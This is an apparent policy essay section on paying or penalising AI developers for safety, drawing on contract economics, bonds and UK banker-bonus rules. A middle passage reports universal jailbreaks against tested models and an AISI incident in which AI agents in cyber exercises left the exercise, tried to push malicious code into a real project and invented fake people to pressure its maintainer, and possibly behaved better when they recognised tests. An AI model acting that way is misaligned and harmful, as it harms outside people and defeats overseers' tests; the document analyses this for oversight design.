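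### What could test every AI developer at once

A newly discovered attack method could serve as a real test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reports that it has found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested, so a reward for complete resistance would go to nobody. But the expert time AISI needed to find one for biological misuse differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government statement, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours and adds that protection still varies across companies. A principal could pay developers whose models resisted a new method for a stated number of hours. This would reward protection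 against misuse by outsiders, but might do nothing to prevent a model from acting dangerously on its own.

A flaw in shared software would be closer to an earthquake. If several developers confine their AI agents with the same open-source program, publishing a flaw in it exposes all of them on a known date. Developers with a second barrier would withstand this, but those that relied on the program alone might not. The principal would still need trustworthy records of what happened inside each company, because otherwise a developer could hide a break-in and collect the reward.

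Stresses like these would probably occur far more often than once in 10,000 years, so the necessary reward would be much smaller. If one occurred every ten years and careless developers failed it 50 percentage points more often than careful ones, $2 billion would be enough in the invented example. But the common event has to be correlated with the rarer harm, as with the curable infections in the Lesotho trial, and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe that could be used to check this.

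If a single catastrophe would leave nobody to pay the reward, the design works only if developers expect any rivals to be careful. A lone developer could still count on its reward, because the state would still exist if its safeguard held. But suppose two developers face the same stress, and a failure by either would destroy everything. If one expects the other to have dropped its safeguard, it expects to lose its own $1 trillion and collect no reward whatever it does. It then has no financial reason to keep its own safeguard.

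### Planted violations

A principal that doesn't want to wait for a stress can stage one. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) gives a theory of how to do this with people whose job is to notice problems. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant, and Bob is supposed to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can make that report without looking. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to look either. Rahman's solution is for Ann sometimes to take money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the other nights only if he doesn't. Bob then has to check the till to know which report will get him paid.

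Many organisations already do something similar. Rahman mentions that US airport security managers superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and that Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks mixes in images of known quality to check that workers are paying attention.

His formal contract also works for a person who reviews payments proposed by an AI agent. Suppose the deployer plants a fraudulent proposal in one case out of 100, the rest are genuine, and a careful check takes effort worth 1 unit to the reviewer. The deployer pays 100/99 units for approving a genuine proposal and 100 units for catching a planted one. A careful reviewer collects 2 units per case on average, or 1 after subtracting the effort. A reviewer who approves everything also ends up with 1 unit, so a slightly higher payment for catching frauds makes checking worthwhile. If the deployer planted a fraud only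 once in 10,000 cases, it would have to pay 10,000 units for catching it. Rahman accepts that very rare tests require impractically large payments.

He also points out that the contract is open to collusion, because a reviewer who is told which cases are planted need not look. Strulovici (2021) is more pessimistic. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, he considers a chain of guardians who watch one another, care only about money, and can strike corrupt bargains with their neighbours to avoid punishment. Monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. Real inspectors may have a conscience, but a developer that stands to lose a large reward could afford a large bribe. The party that funds the reward should not grade the test, since it saves money by declaring a failure. Rahman finds a related problem when the monitor is also the employer, who never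 checks the work because he would have to pay for it.

### A yearly test for developers

Suppose the principal in the invented example tests the developer once a year, without warning. A developer with the safeguard always passes, and a developer without it fails half the time. The reward only needs to be $200 million, because a 50 percent chance of losing it equals the missing $100 million in expected value.

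| Reward | Sum promised | How often a careful developer collects it | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a year without a catastrophe | $1 trillion | 9,998 years in 10,000 | just under $1 trillion |
| For surviving a stress that careless developers always fail | $1 trillion | 1 year in 10,000 | $100 million |
| For surviving a stress that careless developers fail 10 points more often | $1 trillion | 9 years in 10,000 | $900 million |
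| For passing a yearly test that careless developers fail 50 points more often | $200 million | every year | $200 million |

The test has a higher expected cost than a stress that perfectly separates careful developers from careless ones, but the principal never has to pay $1 trillion. Testing more often can remove part of the extra cost. If the developer has to pass two tests a year and a careless one has an independent 50 percent chance of passing each, it fails at least one 75 percent of the time, and the reward falls to about $133 million. The second test adds little if both probe the same weakness.

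All of this assumes that the test measures the real risk. A developer could pass every year by installing a safeguard that the test detects, while the catastrophe depends on something else. The principal would then pay $200 million a year without preventing the catastrophe.

### One test on two developers' models

AISI supplied an unplanned example in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises on simulated networks using seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs, the AI agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

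Of the ten runs, one involved GPT-5.6 Sol and nine involved Mythos 5, which is about 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 21 percent of Mythos 5's. If careful and careless developers differed by that much, the reward in the invented example would have to be about $550 million. Anthropic later replayed the episode from a fixed point in the record. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. A single test can therefore separate models sharply, although Anthropic was replaying an incident that Mythos 5 had already caused.

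It would be much harder to turn such results into payments. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and allowed access to the internet, so it was not testing the models as customers use them. Faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, though agents also broke the limits in runs without that fault. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. A developer that had lost $200 million over such a test could dispute the result on any of these grounds.

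The results also leave open why the models behaved differently. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the model attacked no less often. Yet the model often treated the target as simulated in its reasoning. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. A principal should pay for better training, but a model that only recognises tests may be no safer in use.

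The agents reached real people through an internet connection that AISI had opened to make the exercise realistic. Its investigators say that human vigilance narrowly prevented harm in several cases. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Rahman's theory allows for harmless tests. He notes that the employer could have the worker change the colour of his socks instead of neglecting the job, as long as the monitor has to look to find out. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a forbidden action that seems real but has no effect outside the test.

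## Holding pay back until time has passed

A principal that can neither wait for a real stress nor stage a harmless one can still delay the agent's pay. The agent can lose that pay until the money is handed over, so one large deferred payment can discourage carelessness for many years.

In the invented example, the state added $1 trillion to the developer's stake by paying $1 trillion after every year without a catastrophe. Suppose it instead promises $100 billion for each such year and stops permanently if a catastrophe occurs. A developer that discounts future money at 10 percent a year values these payments at about $1 trillion. Because a catastrophe would end them all, the developer has enough to lose each year. The state pays only a tenth as much as before, but that is still $100 billion a year to prevent $1 billion of expected harm. The scheme does more harm than good if raising and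 paying out the money wastes more than 80 cents of every $100.

Delaying a bonus also lets it depend on evidence from later years. A hidden flaw in an AI model may cause no trouble in the year the model is released but cause a disaster six years later.

Waiting has drawbacks, though. Most people value a payment less the longer they wait for it, so the principal has to promise more. An executive who plans to leave next year cares little about a bonus that he would forfeit by leaving. If he can keep the bonus after he leaves, whether it is paid depends partly on how careful his successor is. He may also sell his claim to the money or borrow against it, and then the buyer or lender bears the loss if there is a disaster.

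### A promise that grows while nothing goes wrong

Biais and colleagues work out the cheapest contract for a manager who must prevent large losses year after year. The manager runs a project that earns a steady profit. Losses occur at random moments, and the principal bears them. The manager can make them less frequent by taking care, which nobody else can observe. He is also less patient than the principal. If the two were equally patient, the principal could postpone pay forever at no cost, and there would be no best contract.

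The contract gives the manager a promise, meaning the present value of everything he can expect to receive. Each loss must reduce the promise by at least c/Δ, the stake in the basic condition. For example, suppose carelessness saves the manager $1 million a year and raises the yearly chance of a loss by 10 percentage points. Each loss must then reduce his promise by at least $10 million. Suppose also that a careful manager has a 5 percent chance of a loss each year, that he discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and that his promise starts at $15 million.

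While no loss occurs, the promised payment grows, at first by about $2 million a year. Of this, $1.5 million makes up for the wait, and $500,000 makes up for the 5 percent chance of losing $10 million.

The manager receives no pay until the promise reaches a threshold. In the model, the threshold depends on how profitable the project is, and here it is assumed to be $30 million. The promise reaches that amount after about five and a half years without a loss. From then on he earns $3.5 million a year, which is just enough to keep the promise at $30 million.

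If a loss then occurs, his pay stops and the promise falls to $20 million. His pay resumes only after more than three years without another loss. The principal cuts the promise by no more than the $10 million needed for deterrence, because keeping a manager careful costs more when his promise is small.

The expense arises when losses come close together. Suppose a second loss occurs a year after the first, and a third a year after that. Just before the third loss the promise is about $14.5 million, so the $10 million cut leaves $4.5 million. A fourth loss could no longer cost the manager $10 million, so the principal shrinks the project to about 45 percent of its size. The manager can then save only 45 percent as much by being careless, and the risk of losing $4.5 million is again enough to deter him.

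A larger project makes carelessness more tempting, so unless expansion is very cheap, the principal allows it only after a good record. As the promise to the manager rises, expansion begins before pay does, because growth makes delaying pay less costly. If the project can grow only slowly, repeated losses eventually shrink it to almost nothing, even though the manager is always careful. If expansion is cheap and the project can grow fast enough relative to how often losses occur, it grows without limit.

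Shrinking a profitable project wastes money, so after a loss both sides might prefer to waive the rule that requires it. Biais and colleagues assume that they cannot. They also cite evidence that real investors use similar terms. Venture capital funds often release new money only when a company reaches agreed milestones, and they do this more often where conflicts of interest seem more severe. However, the model implies that large firms grow faster than small ones, while most data show the opposite.

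The contract suits accidents that a firm can survive and that happen often enough to build up a record. In the invented example, the contract spreads the stake for the safeguard over many years, but that stake, c/Δ, is still $2 trillion.

### A manager with little left to lose

In that contract, only a loss can reduce the promised pay. But most managers also lose future pay when ordinary results are poor, which can leave a careful but unlucky manager with too little at stake.

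DeMarzo and colleagues show how this happens when their model of the hidden gamble runs over time. The manager's promise now rises and falls with the profits he reports. It has to move by λ for every unit of unexpected profit, or he would do better to divert the money. The gamble adds ρ a year to profit, which is worth λρ to him. It also brings a yearly chance δ of a disaster that destroys the business, and with it his promise, w. He gambles whenever

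λρ > δw, or in other words w < λρ/δ.

In the one-period model, the owner had to pay a manager who reported zero output at least λρ/δ. With more than one period, the manager's whole future pay must be worth at least λρ/δ, so the owner doesn't have to pay that amount again every period.

In their numerical example, the business earns 10 a year on average and would be worth 100 if nothing went wrong. The manager keeps everything he diverts (λ = 1). The gamble adds 2 a year (ρ = 2) but has a 5 percent yearly chance of destroying the business (δ = 0.05), an expected loss of up to 5 a year. The manager gambles when his promised pay is below 40 (2 ÷ 0.05). The owner pays him in cash only when his promised pay is above 56.

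While his promised pay is between 40 and 56, the manager plays safe and waits. Luck typically moves yearly profit by about 8 in either direction, and his promised pay moves by the same amount. It also grows by 12 percent a year to make up for the wait, but a run of bad results can still push it below 40. The owner can't hold it above 40, because a manager who lost nothing by reporting poor results would start diverting money. If the promised pay falls to zero, the owner closes the business and recovers 50.

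Because the manager might gamble, the owner holds his pay back for longer, so that he has more to lose. She could also make his pay less sensitive to ordinary profit. If he received half as much of each gain, he would start gambling at 20 instead of 40, but he would also have less reason to work. DeMarzo and colleagues expect owners to accept some loss of effort in order to discourage gambling.

In the model by Biais and colleagues, the owner shrinks the project whenever the manager has so little at stake that he would gamble. DeMarzo and colleagues keep the business at a fixed size, so the owner must either close it or tolerate the gambling. An owner who can reduce the manager's responsibilities after bad results therefore has an advantage over one who can only dismiss him.

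A bonus for surviving a recognisable disaster also helps, and it only has to raise the manager's promised pay to 40. If he has been promised 30, the chance of gaining another 10 is enough to keep him acting safely. The bonus costs the owner 5 percent of 10, or 0.5 a year on average, which she can deduct from the 3.6 a year by which his promised pay would otherwise grow.

The arrangement stops working when the manager's promised future pay is very small. If it has fallen to 1, the bonus would have to be 39, and a 5 percent chance of receiving 39 is worth almost 2 a year, more than the manager is supposed to expect from all his future pay. Giving him that chance for long would cancel the penalty for his poor results. DeMarzo and colleagues find that the bonus greatly improves the investors' return and reduces the need to hold pay back, but that it is still best to let the manager gamble when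 his promised pay is below some level.

### How long to wait

In both of these models, carelessness is dangerous only while it lasts. But a decision can also do lasting damage, as when a lender makes a badly chosen loan or a developer leaves a flaw in an AI model that stays in use. The principal then learns more about the original decision with each year that passes.

Hartman-Glaser, Piskorski and Tchistyi (2009), in *Optimal Securitization with Moral Hazard*, study mortgage underwriters, who decide which borrowers get loans and then sell the loans to investors. Investors can't see how much effort underwriters put into screening borrowers, but they can see which borrowers later default. The best contract pays the underwriter once, after a waiting period. In the version published in 2012, they add that the wait can be short, and that bundling loans together lets investors learn about the underwriter's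 effort sooner. Suppose well-screened loans default at 2 percent a year and badly screened ones at 4 percent. Investors would learn almost nothing from a single loan in its first year, but a bundle of 1,000 would probably produce about 20 defaults if the loans were well screened and about 40 if they were not. Catastrophes are too rare to bundle in this way.

Without a bundle, the principal has to weigh the better evidence from waiting against the agent's impatience. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyzes this choice for decisions whose consequences appear gradually. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) applies the analysis to banks. In its model, a manager makes a hidden, one-time effort to improve risk management, which lowers the bank's chance of failure from then on. The shareholders' cheapest contract pays the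 manager a bonus if the bank has not failed by a certain date.

An AI executive could face a similar decision about whether to spend $200 million of his company's money removing a flaw from a model before release. The flaw would raise the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 for as long as the model stays in use. The executive again receives 1 percent of any saving, so he gains $2 million if he leaves the flaw in. If his other pay depends only on whether a catastrophe occurs in the first year, he needs $20 billion at stake to offset that gain, like the executive who could drop the safeguard. If it depends on the first ten years, leaving the flaw in adds about 1 in 1,000 to the chance that he loses that pay, so $2 billion is enough.

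But the executive discounts future pay more heavily than the shareholders do. In the following table the difference is 10 percentage points a year, and all sums are in today's money:

| Years until the bonus is paid | What it must be worth to the executive | What it costs the shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 billion | $22.1 billion |
| 4 | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 10 | $2 billion | $5.4 billion |
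| 20 | $1 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 30 | $0.7 billion | $13.4 billion |

The cheapest delay is ten years. If the yearly danger is constant, the evidence builds up in proportion to the delay t, while the cost of the executive's impatience multiplies by e^(kt), where k is the difference between the two discount rates. The shareholders' cost is proportional to

e^(kt)/t,

which is lowest when t = 1/k. A more patient executive should wait longer. The rarity of the disaster affects only the size of the bonus, not the best delay.

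The best delay is shorter if the executive could earn a great deal elsewhere. The shareholders then have to pay him a lot anyway, so the bonus can be big enough to influence him after a shorter wait. In a 2019 draft of their general theory, Hoffmann and colleagues find that an agent who dislikes risk should be paid on several dates, and that the results required for the same pay should become more demanding over time.

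### When a regulator requires the delay

A regulator may have reason to interfere even if shareholders choose the cheapest delay, because shareholders may ask for less care than the public would want. In the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, this happens because lenders expect the government to rescue the bank and so lend to it cheaply. Regulators have responded by setting a minimum delay for bonuses.

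Making a manager wait longer for a bonus could make him more or less careful, even if nothing else in his contract changed, because a later bonus depends on more evidence but is worth less to him. The shareholders can also adjust his pay, either by enlarging the bonus to restore the incentive they had chosen or by replacing part of it with salary. The effect of a longer wait therefore depends on how much care they still want to pay for.

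Hoffmann and colleagues compare the minimum delay to a tax on the shareholders, who move toward the levels of care whose cost it raises least. If competition for managers fixes the total value of the manager's pay, shareholders who want more care have to delay his pay for longer. A minimum slightly above the delay they have chosen then raises the cost of the current level of care and of anything lower. It doesn't raise the cost of more care, which would have required a longer delay anyway, so shareholders ask for more care.

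If the manager has poor alternatives, shareholders can also get more care by increasing the bonus without delaying it. The effect of a slightly longer delay then depends on how quickly evidence arrives. When the yearly danger is constant, as in the table, the best delay is the same for every level of care, and a minimum delay slightly above it has no effect on care.

In every case they consider, a long enough minimum delay leads shareholders to settle for less care, because more care requires a larger bonus and a larger bonus costs more to postpone. Suppose again that the AI executive's shareholders would lose $3 trillion in a catastrophe and discount the future at 5 percent a year. The flaw costs them an expected $300 million a year, or $6 billion in today's money, so removing it for $200 million gains them $5.8 billion. With a ten-year delay, the executive's bonus costs $5.4 billion, and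 the shareholders pay it. If a regulator insisted on twenty years, the bonus would cost $7.4 billion, and they would leave the flaw in.

Clawback rules for bonuses add little in this model. Shareholders who have to postpone a bonus already make it depend on the bank surviving until the payment date, because the delay gives them that extra evidence at no cost. When competition fixes the manager's total pay, they also turn part of the bonus into salary, which a bonus clawback doesn't cover. A clawback helps only if it also covers salary and the manager has good alternatives to the job.

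Hoffmann and colleagues see more direct value in capital requirements, which make shareholders fund more of the bank with their own money. Shareholders then lose more when the bank fails, so they want the bank run more carefully. If capital requirements are strong enough, a moderate delay in bonuses can correct the remaining problem, but if they are weak, regulators need long delays together with a clawback that includes salary. This analysis assumes that shareholders work out the cheapest contract correctly. A board that had not considered long delays might do better under a rule that imposed one.

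### What banks and regulators have done

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, adopted principles for bank pay, and national rules followed. According to a 2019 presentation by Hoffmann and colleagues, the EU, which still included Britain, set a minimum deferral of three years and a clawback period of seven for key bank staff. By 2022 the British rules required deferral for three to seven years, depending on the person's role, and allowed clawback for seven to ten. They applied to "material risk takers", employees whose work can seriously affect a bank's risks. Barclays had 1,641 of them in 2017.

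In October 2025 Britain shortened the delay. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now require a deferral period of at least four years for all material risk takers. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes this as a cut from eight years to four for the most senior managers. The eight years included seven years of deferral and up to one more year in which managers could not sell the shares they received. Senior managers can also start collecting their deferred bonuses after one year instead of three.

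Banks can also now pay more of a large bonus immediately. They must defer 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of anything above it. On a bonus of £1 million, they must defer £468,000, compared with £600,000 under the old rules. The regulators kept a one-year ban on selling shares that staff receive immediately, so that staff still have an interest in how the bank does.

The regulators gave several reasons, including Britain's competitiveness, closer alignment with other countries and simpler rules. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), which sets out the final rules, also reports an internal analysis of how long it took to discover the bad outcomes of risk-taking. In recent years, 70 percent of them came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The regulators chose a four-year minimum, although one respondent had asked for three years on the grounds that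 most bad outcomes appear by then.

That is useful evidence about how long to wait for ordinary misconduct and bad bets. But 30 percent of the discovered outcomes took more than four years to come to light, and the analysis could not include undiscovered ones. The evidence is a poor guide to rare disasters, most of which would not occur within any period that a bank could study. If a decision adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of disaster every year, it adds only about 4 in 10,000 to the chance of losing a bonus deferred for four years. The figures also concern the discovery of bad outcomes, so they don't show whether deferral made bankers take fewer risks.

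The PRA argues that other rules can deal with problems that appear late. Banks are expected to freeze unpaid bonuses while they investigate an employee, and they can reduce a bonus from one year for misconduct in another. Longer clawback periods also remain in place. But freezing works only if someone suspects the employee before the last payment, and a bank can't reduce another bonus unless the employee is still due one.

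The regulators also let banks apply the new periods to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid. A senior banker who took risks in 2022 expecting to wait seven years for the full reward could now receive it after four. This departs from the theory, in which the parties can't change the contract later. If managers expect regulators to relax the rules again, a long deferral will influence them less than its official length suggests.

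Another safeguard the PRA cited relies partly on the Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives responsible for what happens in their area. This safeguard may also become narrower. The Bank of England's *Regulators unveil plans to simplify Senior Manager and Certification Regime* (2026) announces proposals that would greatly reduce the number of financial roles subject to enhanced checks.

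The clearest change in banks' behavior has been in the mix of salary and bonus. When the EU capped bankers' bonuses relative to their salaries, major British banks introduced fixed allowances that raised pay without counting as bonuses. At HSBC these could reach 150 percent of base salary. Britain removed the cap in 2023, and the regulators hope that shorter deferral will encourage banks to move pay back into bonuses, which they can reduce after bad decisions. The Straits Times' *HSBC moves to Wall Street bonus model, cuts fixed-pay deals* reports that HSBC will phase out the allowances and switch to larger bonuses from the start of 2028, after Barclays announced a similar change. Banks introduced the allowances because of the cap, not deferral, but Hoffmann and colleagues predict this kind of substitution when rules restrict only bonuses. If the banks do move more pay into bonuses, a shorter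 delay could leave their staff with more to lose in the first four years and less afterward.

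## Who puts up the money: bonuses, refundable bonds, insurance refunds and penalties

So far the principal has put up the extra money that the agent stands to lose. The agent can put it up instead by depositing a refundable bond, paying an insurance premium that is partly refunded if no failure occurs, or facing a fine if one does.

### Four arrangements with one incentive

Suppose a firm can save $50,000 a year by skipping a precaution, and that skipping it raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 2 percent. By the basic condition, the firm needs at least $5 million at stake. The following arrangements each put $6 million at stake:

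| Arrangement | Firm pays in at the start of the year | Firm's result without an accident | Firm's result after an accident | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | nothing | gains $6 million | gains nothing | $6 million |
| Refundable bond | $6 million | breaks even | loses $6 million | $6 million |
| Premium refund | $6.2 million | loses $0.2 million | loses $6.2 million | $6 million |
| Fine | nothing | breaks even | loses $6 million | $6 million |

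In every row, carelessness adds one percentage point to the firm's chance of ending up $6 million worse off. That costs the firm $60,000 a year on average, which is more than it saves by skipping the precaution, so it takes the precaution.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2017), in *Carrots vs. Sticks*, show that rewards and punishments remain equivalent even when the principal makes mistakes. Let e be the cost of care, ε₁ the chance that a careful agent misses the reward, and ε₂ the chance that a careless agent collects it. The reward must be at least

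e ÷ (1 − ε₁ − ε₂),

and a punishment subject to the same mistakes must be just as large. In the invented AI example, ε₁ is 2 in 10,000 and ε₂ is 9,997 in 10,000, so the formula gives the same $2 trillion stake as the basic condition. Rarity makes fines as large as bonuses.

The equivalence has exceptions. People respond more to losing $100 than to gaining it if an extra dollar matters less to them as they grow richer, or if they hate losses. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest add that nobody has tested most of the differences they describe.

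### Who pays when nothing happens

The principal pays the $6 million bonus to a careful firm in 99 years out of 100 and collects the fine in only one. The contrast is greater in the AI example, where the state would pay the bonus almost every year and collect a fine in only two years out of 10,000. Under a rule that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest take from the economist Donald Wittman, if paying a reward and imposing a punishment cost the principal the same, it should use rewards when fewer than half of the agents will comply, and punishments otherwise.

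They also distinguish rewards for agents whom the principal has checked and found compliant from rewards for everyone it has not caught. A no-disaster reward is the second kind. It suits cases in which evidence can prove misconduct but never good conduct, such as bribery, where an official nobody has denounced may still be corrupt. The drawback is that the principal pays many agents whose conduct it has learned nothing about. A stress-conditional reward largely avoids this problem.

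A threat also has the advantage that it can be reused after the target complies. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) gives the example of a criminal who threatens to destroy a $100 painting unless its owner pays $90. The owner pays, but the criminal repeats the threat the next day and the owner pays again, spending $180 in total to save a painting worth $100. If the criminal had offered a $100 reward instead, he would have spent it on the first day. The same threat can also work on many people. A dictator with a single bullet can threaten citizens one after another, and each will obey to avoid being shot.

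In the formal version, two agents must each spend C to comply. The principal needs 2C to reward both, but a single punishment of C is enough if both agents know that it will fall entirely on the first agent in a fixed order who disobeys. The first agent complies, which leaves the punishment available for the second, who complies too. This fails if the agents can coordinate, since they would do better to disobey together and share one punishment. A handful of AI developers could probably coordinate more easily than the citizens of a country.

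Like a threat, a deposited bond can be reused. The firm can leave this year's $6 million on deposit for next year, while the principal has to find money for a new bonus every year. This advantage is slightly smaller for accidents than in the story of the painting, because even a careful firm sometimes has an accident and loses its deposit.

### Who has enough to lose

The table assumes that the firm has $6 million. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that the agent's wealth limits the punishment and the principal's wealth limits the reward. Using both, as the reward in the AI example does, raises the maximum stake to their combined wealth.

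Asking the developer to deposit its existing $1 trillion would add nothing to that stake. The deposit would still stop the developer from paying the money out to shareholders before a catastrophe, and victims would not have to go to court to recover it. To raise the stake to $2 trillion, the shareholders would have to put in $1 trillion of new money.

Whoever posted the bond would earn interest on it and lose it only in a catastrophe. But if they wanted a return 1 percentage point above that interest, the bond would cost them $10 billion a year, ten times the expected harm it averts.

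If the developer borrowed the deposit, the lender would bear the loss, as with a loan against a deferred bonus. The deposit would then give the developer more reason to be careful only if the lender required precautions or charged less to borrowers who took them.

### Which firms enter, and whether they believe the promise

Rewards attract firms to an activity, while punishments deter them. With the bonus in the table, even a careless firm would collect an average of $5.88 million a year, which might be enough to make people start such firms. The precaution halves each firm's chance of an accident, so if the bonus doubled the number of firms, there would be as many accidents as before. Wittman therefore recommended rewarding activities that benefit other people and punishing those that harm them.

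An entry fee can offset this. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest cite a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to pay police officers well, so that they would fear losing their jobs over a bribe, and to charge them to join the force. If a firm had to pay $6 million before it could earn a $6 million bonus, the bonus would become a refundable bond.

The party that acts last can also cheat. After a year without an accident, the principal may refuse to pay the bonus. With a fine or a bond, it may claim that there was an accident when there was none. The temptation is especially clear with a bond, since the principal already has the money. One remedy is to send any forfeited money to somebody else, so that the principal gains nothing from a false accusation. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest discuss sharing it among the agents who complied, which also strengthens their incentive to comply.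 Among AI developers, however, each company would then profit from a disaster at another, as with the put options considered earlier.

### A bond for the worst plausible damage

*A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed a bond for activities whose environmental effects nobody can yet predict. Costanza and Perrings objected that the usual methods of regulation lead to lawsuits, obfuscation and government intrusion into firms, and discourage long-term solutions. When a firm begins such an activity, it deposits a sum equal to the worst damage that seems plausible at the time. It gets the money back, with part of the interest, as it shows that the damage has not happened or will be smaller than feared. If the damage happens, the deposit pays for repairs and compensation.

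Suppose a company wants to use a new chemical that could plausibly do $100 million of damage, and deposits that amount. A later study rules out the worst effect, groundwater contamination, which reduces the possible damage to $40 million, so the company gets $60 million back. If tying up money costs the company 5 percent a year, it saves $3 million for each year sooner that it completes the study. If it faced only liability, with no deposit, it would pay nothing for not knowing the risk until the harm appeared.

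This incentive to investigate matters most for activities without precedent. Perrings argues in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that such activities have no history from which to calculate probabilities, so the only information about their future effects comes from research done before they begin.

With a bond equal to the whole harm, the principal also doesn't have to work out what a safeguard costs or how much danger it averts, because a firm that will lose the full value of any harm has reason to weigh those things itself. But the principal must then estimate the worst plausible harm, which is $10 trillion for the developer in the AI example. No company could deposit that much, so the requirement would amount to a ban until research had ruled out most of the harm. Someone who thinks the technology should wait for that research might see this as an advantage.

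Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, compare environmental bonds with deposits that employers might take from workers against shirking. They raise three difficulties: firms may not have the cash, the law may restrict such contracts, and whoever holds the bond may have an incentive to keep it unfairly, a form of moral hazard. An employer can accuse a diligent worker of shirking and keep the deposit. An environmental agency can likewise hold on to a bond by repeatedly finding reasons why damage might still appear. The cash requirement also excludes poor firms, even careful ones.

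The objection about who holds the deposit is easier to meet than the one about cash. An independent trustee can hold it, and a court or expert panel can decide when to release it. A firm without cash can use a surety bond, under which an insurer pays if the firm does not, but an insurer has to be willing to write the bond. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025), Emerick questioned whether new bonds proposed for oil and gas wells in New Mexico were feasible in the surety and insurance markets. He warned that without clear definitions, firms' obligations could expand well beyond what the law authorizes. Insurers would find it even harder to price a bond against a kind of damage that has never occurred.

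### One fund for reward or punishment

In *Reversible Rewards*, Ben-Shahar and Bradford (2011) propose a way to get more incentive out of the same money. An enforcer irrevocably places money in a fund. The other party receives the fund as a reward if it complies; otherwise, the enforcer may use the money only to pay for punishing that party.

In their example, a violator gains $80 from an activity that does $100 of harm to the enforcer. Each dollar of punishment costs the enforcer $1.50, so a punishment big enough to deter the violator costs $120. That threat isn't credible, because punishing would cost the enforcer more than the harm does. The enforcer could pay the violator $80 to stop, but a fund of slightly more than $48 is enough if it goes to the violator for stopping and is otherwise spent on punishment. The fund would pay for a punishment of about $32, leaving a violator who carries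 on with about $80 − $32 = $48, slightly less than the reward.

More generally, let b be the violator's gain, and suppose that a punishment of size s costs the enforcer a + ks. A fund of U can then pay for a punishment of (U − a)/k. The violator complies if

U ≥ b − (U − a)/k, or in other words U ≥ (a + kb)/(1 + k).

If punishment has no fixed cost and each dollar of it costs one dollar to impose, the fund needs only half of b. The fund can be smaller still if the punishment would also stop the harm, because the enforcer would then be willing to add its own money. In the example, just over $8 would be enough.

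Ben-Shahar and Bradford suggest using such a fund to enforce safety standards in offshore drilling. Oil companies would pay into it through royalties, which would be higher for dangerous wells and for companies with a history of accidents. The fund would reward careful companies and use the rewards that careless companies failed to earn to pay for action against them. If the government could not take the money back, the fund would also bind a later administration that cared less about safety. Ben-Shahar and Bradford acknowledge that people could misuse the method. For instance, a dominant company could offer to pay a rival to leave the market and threaten to spend the same money on a price war if the rival stayed.

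This mechanism would work less well for a catastrophe. If the developer has already lost everything, the enforcer has nothing more to take, so the punishment adds no deterrence and the reward has to be as large as before. The fund could still pay for prosecuting executives, who may fear prison. It would work better with a test that a developer can fail and survive. In the earlier example of a yearly test, the developer needed a reward of $200 million for passing. If each dollar of enforcement cost the developer a dollar, a $100 million fund would give the same incentive, because the developer would gain $100 million by passing and lose $100 million by failing. But a developer with $1 trillion could easily pay a $200 million fine, and threatening that fine would cost the state even less than the fund if the developer believed the state would impose it.

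### Texas oil and gas producers

One of the best field tests of bonding took place in the Texas oil industry, where small companies could abandon leaking wells and avoid the cost by going bankrupt. According to an American Economic Association summary, a 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance against damage that their own assets would not cover. Insurers based premiums on a company's safety record and its ability to pay environmental costs.

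Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the effects using the state's administrative records. Drillers renewed their licenses in different months, so the requirement reached them at different times. Boomhower could also compare small firms with large ones, which could pay for their damage anyway. Among small firms, environmental results improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks it may have been costing society more than it was worth.

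According to an earlier draft of his study, about 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately, most of them small firms with poor environmental records. Oil production fell by about 4 percent among the smallest 80 percent of firms and did not change among the largest 20 percent, which produced most of the oil.

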